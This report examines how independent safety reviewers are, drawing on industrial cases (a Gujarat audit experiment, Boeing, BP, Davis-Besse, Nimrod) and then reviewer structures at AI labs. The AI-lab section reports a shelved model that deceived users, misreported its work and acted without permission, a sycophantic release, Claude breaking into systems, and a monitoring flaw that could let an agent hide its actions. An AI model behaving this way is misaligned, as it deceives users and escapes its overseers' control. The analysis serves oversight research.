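The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of these factories, which showed how accurate the ordinary audits were. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 7% of the factories were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

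Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This figure depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom closed a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it ordered or threatened closure, or cut off the electricity, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Truthful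 reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment tests the budget and career aspects of independence. The auditors' access to the factories stayed the same, and they gained no power to stop production. The experiment also tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeated readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus.

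Gujarat's auditors could have measured accurately but often chose not to report the truth. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about reviewers who conceal faults, but much weaker evidence about those who honestly overlook them.

Duflo and colleagues cite two field studies that found a similar problem in credit rating. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one rating agency and found that the internal team monitoring the ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. These studies are weaker evidence than the experiment because other differences between the teams or agencies could explain some of the results.

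### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers approve much of the work on its behalf. These employees usually know the design better than government engineers do, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them.

In September 2020, a US House committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of complaining about it. The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency.

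The survey is good evidence that many of these employees felt pressure, but it does not show that pressure caused Boeing to misjudge the hazard from MCAS. Some engineers may have sincerely believed that airline pilots would react faster.

Boeing later changed the unit's reporting lines so that these employees were further from the managers of aircraft programmes. In February 2024, an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

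### BP and the argument for a strong central function

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board traced some of the causes to BP's organisation. The refinery had belonged to Amoco, whose central safety group included specialists in preventing fires and explosions. After the companies merged, BP dismantled the group and gave much of its work to the business units, whose managers were also trying to cut costs. Several studies and audits had described serious problems at the refinery, but BP did not fix them before the explosion.

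Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, examined the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in *Failure to Learn* (2008). In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that a company's structure creates its culture. If a safety engineer reports to a refinery's manager, the manager can influence the engineer's pay and overrule their advice. Hopkins would have the engineer report to a more senior specialist, in a chain that leads to an executive who answers directly to the chief executive. The refinery manager would still be responsible for running the plant safely, but the engineer could take a disagreement to someone above the manager.

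He applied similar reasoning to the Deepwater Horizon disaster in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig and killed 11 people. Earlier that day, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings indicated that it was not, but the people on the rig persuaded one another that the readings had a harmless explanation. No rule required them to consult an engineer onshore, who would have been less influenced by the group's discussion and the wish to finish the job.

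BP moved towards Hopkins's position after the disaster. In September 2010 it announced a new safety and operational risk division, whose head would report to the chief executive. The division would place its own staff in the business units and have the power to intervene in their technical work.

Hopkins draws on detailed inquiries, which can establish who knew about a danger and who could overrule them. But investigators start from a disaster and rarely look at companies with the same structure that avoided one. They also know the outcome, which can make the structure seem more important than it was. At Texas City, years of underspending had left equipment in poor condition, and a stronger central safety group might have changed little unless it could also secure money for repairs.

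### Separate reviewers at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had the separate quality assurance staff that American rules require. For years, water containing boric acid leaked through cracked tubes in the reactor's steel lid. On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers found a football-sized hole in the lid, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

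The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was never meant to hold the pressure. The NRC explains that if the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems. Workers found the hole by chance while repairing a cracked tube, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC's investigation.

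The plant's quality auditors had examined the work on the lid and, in 2000, praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning off boric acid, although a large amount remained. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, later concluded that its quality staff had not held the plant to a higher safety standard than the managers they were supposed to challenge.

The NRC's inspectors also missed the problem, although they did not work for the plant. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion but that its oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant. Inspectors had seen some signs of corrosion but had not recognised their importance. One reason may be that many people at the plant and elsewhere in the industry then believed boric acid would dry on the hot lid and do little damage.

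Outside experts on a review board can have the same problem if managers choose what they see. *Operational Reactor Safety*, a set of lecture notes on the accident, advises such boards to do more than listen to management presentations. At Davis-Besse, someone needed to look closely at the metal under the deposits.

FirstEnergy responded by creating a vice-president for oversight, who reported to the head of its nuclear company. It evidently thought its reviewers needed more independence as well as higher standards.

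### The Nimrod's independent adviser

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the government's independent review of the loss and published it in 2009.

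The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and a separate company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ still supported the work, without having read BAE Systems' reports.

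QinetiQ had no part in writing the Nimrod safety case, but it worked for the ministry team that wanted it finished. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's criticisms, including that the team failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The Nimrod loss is therefore stronger evidence against token independence than against a reviewer with secure funding and a clear duty to investigate.

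Better funding alone might not have been enough. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. An adviser who shared that assumption would have had little reason to look for a dangerous pipe. Haddon-Cave recommended a stronger, independent airworthiness regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

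### Knowledge that reviewers lose

Critics of separation argue that distant reviewers miss what people learn by running a system, such as which alarms are unreliable and which written procedures nobody follows.

David Woods, a safety researcher, wrote in *How to Design a Safety Organization* (2006) that a safety group should be independent, involved in the work, informed about it and able to tell managers something useful. These aims conflict, because a group distant enough from the work to disagree freely may not know what is happening in it.

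Hopkins has also written about an accident in which engineers' distance from the plant did harm. In the early 1990s, the oil company Esso moved engineers from its gas plant at Longford, Australia, to its offices in Melbourne. On 25 September 1998, operators let hot oil into equipment that had become dangerously cold. The metal broke, and the explosion and fire killed two workers. A royal commission concluded that the move had deprived the plant's staff of the engineers' expertise and of daily contact with them.

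The Longford engineers' job was to support operations as well as check them, so the case is stronger evidence about physical distance than about reporting lines. A company can keep a specialist at the plant and still have a senior specialist elsewhere decide that person's pay. BP planned roughly this arrangement for its new safety division in 2010.

Rotating reviewers between sites would make them less likely to adopt the operators' view of what is normal, but each new reviewer would need time to learn the plant. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that financial auditors may need to stay with a client for more than a year because learning a company's books takes so long.

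### Paper compliance

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injuries. Filling in a risk assessment is safety work, but it contributes to the safety of work only if it leads someone to remove or control a danger.

They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. Injury prevention is very hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of their safety work instead. This still has a use, they say, because a company that couldn't convince its regulators and customers that it was doing enough couldn't stay in business. But a reviewer could check all the documents and learn little about the danger.

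Researchers use the term "safety clutter" for safety activities that build up without making work safer. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in the Australian construction industry, including contractors, regulators and union officials. One described 32-page instructions for doing a job safely, which workers could not be expected to remember. Another said that because nobody read such documents, companies had added a short risk assessment card that repeated much of the same content.

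Some of the clutter came from independent reviewers. A contractor told the researchers that clients' auditors reviewed his company's safety system four or five times a year and disagreed about what it should contain, so the company kept rewriting it. Each auditor was independent of the company, but together they may have taken its attention away from the building site.

Healthcare workers have similar complaints. *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (Halligan, Janes and Conner, 2023) surveyed staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork and duplicated tasks. A larger construction study combined three focus groups of 29 safety professionals with about 200 hours of observation at 11 sites, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026).

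These studies show that many people who do the work regard part of the paperwork as useless. They are much weaker evidence that this paperwork causes accidents, because interviews and focus groups can't measure its effect on injuries. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly tested what happens when companies remove it. A form that looks pointless may occasionally prompt someone to notice a missing guardrail. Managers also create clutter themselves, so making outside reviewers less independent would not necessarily get rid of it.

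### When each person relies on the other

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave three reasons, which could also apply to safety reviewers:

- **Common-mode error.** One fault can defeat several protections at once. A new guard might be working for the attackers, for example, and help them past the others.
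- **Social shirking.** Each guard may take less care because others are also watching.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who believe that the site has become safer may take more risks.

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, similarly argued that the effort people put into checking for errors depends on how reliable they think the other checks are. For example, a reviewer may read a draft quickly because its author has a reputation for care.

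Hopkins found something like this at the Macondo well. In his account, people relied on other safeguards to make up for weaknesses in their own. The people who planned the cement job could rely on the later pressure test to reveal a bad seal, and the people who ran the test were already confident in the cement.

Sagan's argument about shirking depends heavily on how much each person's effort falls as more people are added. In one of his examples, a single guard stops 75% of attacks, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are each 60% effective and, if they act independently, together stop 84% of attacks. Five guards together stop about 56%, and six stop none.

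Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that no public data supported this rate of decline. If each new guard instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards would stop about 92% of attacks, and with a multiplier of 0.95 they would stop about 99%. Bunn added that guards might become more effective in larger numbers, because they might be more willing to stand and fight and there would be enough of them to ensure that nobody handled a critical task alone.

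Later work was also mostly theoretical, so it did not settle the matter. Ghaffarzadegan's (2008) computer simulation of a guard force, in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a mathematical model in which people relax so much when others join them that the system becomes less reliable. Both results depend on assumptions about how people behave. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

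Bunn suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already use to test their guards. Teams independent of the guards would design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence of their own shirking. However, guards know when an exercise is under way and may be more alert than usual.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Two reviewers' mistakes may overlap only in part, which a formula can take into account. Suppose the first misses a share p of all faults and the second misses a share q. If c is the correlation between their misses, then:

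chance that both miss a fault = pq + c√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term, pq, is the chance that both reviewers would miss the fault if their mistakes were unrelated (a correlation of 0). The rest of the formula adds the effect of any correlation between their mistakes. If their miss rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same faults.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The square root is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 8 percentage points, for a total of 12%. The table shows this and other combinations.

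| First reviewer misses | Second reviewer misses | Correlation (c) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 40% | 0 | 8% |

If the first reviewer misses 200 of 1,000 faults, a second reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's catches 160 of those 200 and leaves 40. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer who is just as good overall catches only 80 and leaves 120.

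The last two rows of the table show that a second reviewer's usefulness depends on how much their mistakes overlap with the first reviewer's, as well as on their skill. Someone who misses 40% of faults for unrelated reasons is as useful here as someone who misses only 10% but tends to make the first reviewer's mistakes. The correlation between their misses can be negative if the second reviewer deliberately looks where the first is weak. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of −0.25, would never miss the same fault.

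The formula can also account for shirking, which worried Sagan. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and both reviewers become less careful because they rely on each other. If each one's miss rate rises from 20% to about 31%, together they will miss 20% of faults, the same as one careful reviewer. If it rises further, they will miss more faults than one careful reviewer would.

These numbers are only illustrations. To estimate the correlation, an organisation would need records of many known faults and of who missed each one. Few organisations have such records for serious accidents, which are rare.

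### What separate management cannot supply

If the same manager can punish both engineers and reviewers for delaying a launch, both may keep quiet about the same awkward result. Giving reviewers a different boss and a secure salary should help in that case, and the Gujarat experiment is good evidence that changes of this kind can make reports more truthful.

Having reviewers report to a different manager will not help much if they are honest but have the same information and beliefs as the team. At Davis-Besse, the operator's auditors and the government's inspectors worked for different organisations, and both failed to recognise the corrosion. If a fault does not appear in the test results, everyone who relies on those results will miss it, regardless of their number or employer.

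A separately managed reviewer can still find a mistake in the team's reasoning, or refuse to approve a change because the evidence is too thin. To find a fault that the team's tests cannot detect, the reviewer needs another source of evidence, such as a different test or a direct inspection. In Gujarat, the colleges took their own samples at the factories. If they had only reread the auditors' reports, they would have seen many readings just below the legal limit. They could have suspected fraud, but they would not have known how much the factories were polluting.

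## How independent are the reviewers at AI labs?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision to release a model. Safety reviewers advise him, and the board can overrule him. Other labs also leave the decision to senior executives, though they differ in who advises those executives and how much outsiders can see.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

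OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders may reject. The leaders also choose the group's members, normally for a year at a time. OpenAI may ask outside experts to help the group assess a proposed release. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, oversees the leaders' decisions.

The group has good access to information, because its members work inside the company and can presumably see most of what they need. It is weaker on the other three parts of independence, because its members answer to the people who want to launch the model, and those people can ignore the group's advice and decline to reappoint anyone who objects too often.

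OpenAI's board committee is further from management than it used to be. When the company created it in May 2024, its members included Altman, the chief scientist and the head of security, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Some of the people overseeing safety decisions were also making them. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In October 2025, California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI change its business structure, Fortune (2025) reported. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had dealt with a risk, but he would not say whether the committee had ever done so.

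Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano would also observe the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, without a vote. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Since he was willing to write this on joining, he may well be willing to oppose a launch.

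The committee's main weakness is probably its limited access to information. Its members work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so they can't object to a training run or a new tool if nobody tells them about it.

### Three vetoes over a training run

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI proposed that several senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case for a frontier training run. Each of them could veto the run, according to IT之家. The research leaders would also be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would consider this in their performance reviews.

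There is a good case for making research leaders responsible for safety. They choose the tasks in a training run and decide how much time to spend containing the model, so they can prevent faults that a reviewer could only find later. They also know which shortcuts their team has taken. If their pay depends partly on safety, they have less reason to leave the problem to someone else. Similarly, in the SUBSAFE programme, the officer who builds a submarine is also responsible for meeting its safety requirements.

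Some of the people who decide whether a run goes ahead also want it to happen. Their votes cannot force it through, since any one of the three leaders can stop it. But the research leader and the chief scientist are responsible for making models more capable, so the head of safety may be the only one of them whose main job is to find reasons to stop. The head of safety also has to rely on a safety case that the research leaders are responsible for. Performance reviews could make this worse if managers reward a low number of reported incidents, because a team can achieve that by reporting less.

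A separate authority grants exceptions in the Navy's submarine programme, and OpenAI's proposal has no authority as separate as that. thezvi would ideally also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power is not concentrated at one level of management. More vetoes would not help if a decision never reached the people who hold them, and this problem was part of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

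### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI's head of safety became less separate from research in July 2026, when the company merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his job on an interim basis, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer (aidatumpoint, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*). A head of safety who vetoed a training run might therefore be opposing two levels of their own management.

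Chen told staff that the merger would give safety teams an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. He also said that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate, according to Gizmodo. Both reasons are plausible. A reviewer who joins at the design stage can suggest a safer method before anyone spends months on a dangerous one. But critics warned that a safety team reporting to the people it checks has less power to delay them, the same risk Hopkins described at BP's refinery.

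OpenAI had already closed three teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI:

- **Superalignment.** OpenAI set up this team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Leike complained that the team had not received the promised computing power, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. Altman later said the company would keep to the 20% figure for safety work.
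- **AGI Readiness.** This team advised on how OpenAI and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wanted to work with fewer constraints and said that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, Fortune (2024) reported.
- **Mission Alignment.** OpenAI closed this team in February 2026 after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". TechCrunch reported that the company described the change as routine reorganisation. Achiam resigned in July.

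OpenAI also disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team that month.

These closures are limited evidence about release decisions, because the three teams mostly did research or gave advice and did not approve launches. Their former members may also have continued similar work elsewhere in the company. The effect on careers is more worrying, because a safety researcher who has seen several teams close and their leaders leave may hesitate to challenge the research department.

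### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later models.

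This is good evidence that an internal review can stop a release at OpenAI. The company found the faults in its own tests before the public used the model, and gave up a launch it had planned for October. In April 2025, by contrast, it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

OpenAI has not explained who made the decision, whether any senior leader wanted to launch anyway, or what part the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee played. So it is impossible to tell whether safety staff overruled a manager or everyone agreed. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is both unsafe and a bad product, so safety and sales staff may have wanted the same thing.

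OpenAI also had fairly little to lose from the decision, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company was already under heavy criticism for its agents' behaviour. A harder test of the reviewers' independence would be a case where customers loved a model, competitors were about to match it, and only the safety reviewers considered its fault serious.

### Anthropic's officer, testers and trustees

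Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether the company's safeguards were adequate to proceed. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone this senior should be able to see any test result and delay a launch. But Kaplan also helped lead the research that produced the models, so his interests were divided.

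Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose explicit task, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, is to show by experiment how the company's methods for aligning its models could fail. The team's members therefore have a reason to look for problems, and they can produce their own evidence instead of reviewing other people's. But they still work for Anthropic, and its executives decide what to do with their findings.

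Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they lose no money if a launch is delayed. However, choosing directors is a slow way to influence a decision about a particular model, and the trustees rely on others to tell them about problems.

In the third version of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic also promised to have outside experts review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers would see a complete or lightly redacted report and publish their assessment. Anthropic said at the time that its models did not yet require this, but it had already tried something similar in 2025, when METR reviewed its report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised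 parts of the reasoning. This kind of review can expose a bad argument, but reviewers would need more access to discover evidence that the company had overlooked or left out.

In September 2026, Anthropic also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. It is less clear how far it has kept this promise. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems, but investigating known failures is a narrower task than overseeing a company's everyday work.

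### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When a Google DeepMind model reaches a warning threshold, committees such as the company's AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with the risk. Google's wider Trust and Compliance Council may also take part. The councils have more power than advisers because they approve plans, and the parent company's council is at least somewhat separate from the team that trained the model. But Google chooses the members, and outsiders have little information about how often the councils reject a plan.

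Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team decides whether to release a model after receiving an assessment of the remaining risk. The leaders can approve the release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. The research and product teams take part in the assessment, and reviewers from other fields join them when necessary. Meta therefore has a clear procedure for stopping a model, but the people who prepare much of the evidence may also want the model released.

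xAI's 2025 framework assigns each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, to a "risk owner" responsible for reducing it. This may prevent everyone from assuming that somebody else is dealing with the problem, but it does not create a separate reviewer. In February 2026, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company. Elon Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job, and dismissed separate safety departments as a way to reassure outsiders. Some critics of separation would agree that everyone should be responsible. But an engineer who is responsible for safety along with everything else still has to persuade a manager to delay a launch, and it helps to have someone else whose job is to take the engineer's side.

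### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Several AI developers have given outsiders more access since early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies had to approve any confidential information in the public report.

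METR and Redwood Research then tested OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who used OpenAI's devices and had an escort on its premises. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

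The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find faults that a company has missed. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

A separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also hurried. The three investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually spent six there, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. More time or more people would probably have made their findings more reliable.

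Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". The company's November agreements with four outside organisations cover a first round of assessments. As thezvi describes the terms, their work differs a good deal:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for its four-month investigation of whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. Besides looking at training and internal use, it will check whether tests can provoke such behaviour and whether the models' reasoning would give them away. Apollo will see selected models, training data and monitoring records.
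- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose its own priorities within that run and examine saved models, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second assessment, of its monitors, but not yet on what it will cover.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right behaviour. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks' work in early 2027, including how test results affect releases.
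- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Goodfire's work is closer to technical support than to review, and thezvi compares it to contract work. The other three are better placed to challenge OpenAI because they have their own employers and can run their own tests. None of them can stop a training run or a release, and at most they can publish what they find.

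Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. If OpenAI removes confidential evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its findings. But Apollo can publish information it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would need to find the records or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

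The limits on conversations attracted the most criticism. Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This may discourage employees from sharing embarrassing stories. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

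Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the most basic point.

OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, apparently over how they shared information during work with outsiders. All three have since criticised the arrangements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. His dismissal gives him a reason to be hostile, but he knows better than most what outside investigators need. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more cautious about talking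 to assessors.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a careless assessor could expose trade secrets or dangerous methods. But OpenAI could protect secrets by controlling what assessors publish, without so closely restricting whom they speak to.

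The table compares the main reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Reviewer | Reporting line | Budget and career | Information | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Company leaders appoint its members | Probably extensive | Recommends only |
| OpenAI's head of safety systems | Vice-president of research and safety | OpenAI | Probably extensive | Veto over frontier training runs, if OpenAI adopts its guidelines |
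| OpenAI's board committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | Outside management | Mostly what management reports | Can have a release delayed |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior executive | Anthropic | Probably extensive | Shared with the chief executive in the 2024 policy |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Apollo employs the team | Selected models, records and staff | None |

None of these reviewers has all three of a separate employer, free access and the power to stop work. Those with the best information mostly depend on the company for their careers, and the most independent reviewers have to ask the company for information.

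### Jonas Schuett's case for internal audit

An internal audit team, the third of the three lines that Schuett recommends for AI companies, could help fill this gap. Its members would work inside the company but report to the board. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,500 internal audit professionals, 75% of those who knew the three lines model said their organisation followed it.

The auditor would mainly help directors judge how far to trust what managers report. If a chief risk officer told the board that a model had passed its safety tests, the head of audit could add that the tests left out long conversations, or that the people who designed the model had also interpreted the results. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett suggests that auditors examine how a company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and interview staff about whether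 they follow the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, auditors would give the board committee a source of information that does not pass through Altman.

Auditors could also take complaints from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a manager is ignoring a warning could speak to someone outside that manager's control without taking secrets out of the company. Auditors do not usually do this, but it would suit a lab where staff are afraid to talk to outside assessors.

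Schuett acknowledges that audit slows decisions down and that managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people seem to understand both auditing and advanced AI, so he would train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. He considers outside auditors a useful addition, because managers have less influence over them, but thinks they may lack context and see the company only briefly.

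Big technology companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, already have internal auditors, but Schuett thinks they often neglect the risks that AI poses to society. Those companies could assign some of their auditors to assess those risks. Smaller labs without an audit team would have to create one. Schuett thinks that developers should not "grade their own homework", so governments will eventually have to regulate frontier AI and might require labs to have internal auditors.

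### Audits under law and voluntary agreements

The European Union's Code of Practice already moves some way towards this. Companies that sign its safety chapter must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about serious risks, and the Code gives the head of internal audit as an example. They must also have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, though they choose these evaluators themselves. This requirement doesn't apply if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company cannot find suitable evaluators.

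California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and explain in its reports on new models how far they were involved. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. These protections give internal reviewers a little more job security, though suing after a dismissal is slow.

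Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. California's registry of AI auditors could make it easier to tell which firms are qualified, but it would not by itself make them independent, because a lab could still hire the most lenient firm on the list. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such rules would work better if someone other than the lab assigned and paid the auditors, and somebody else repeated part of their work.

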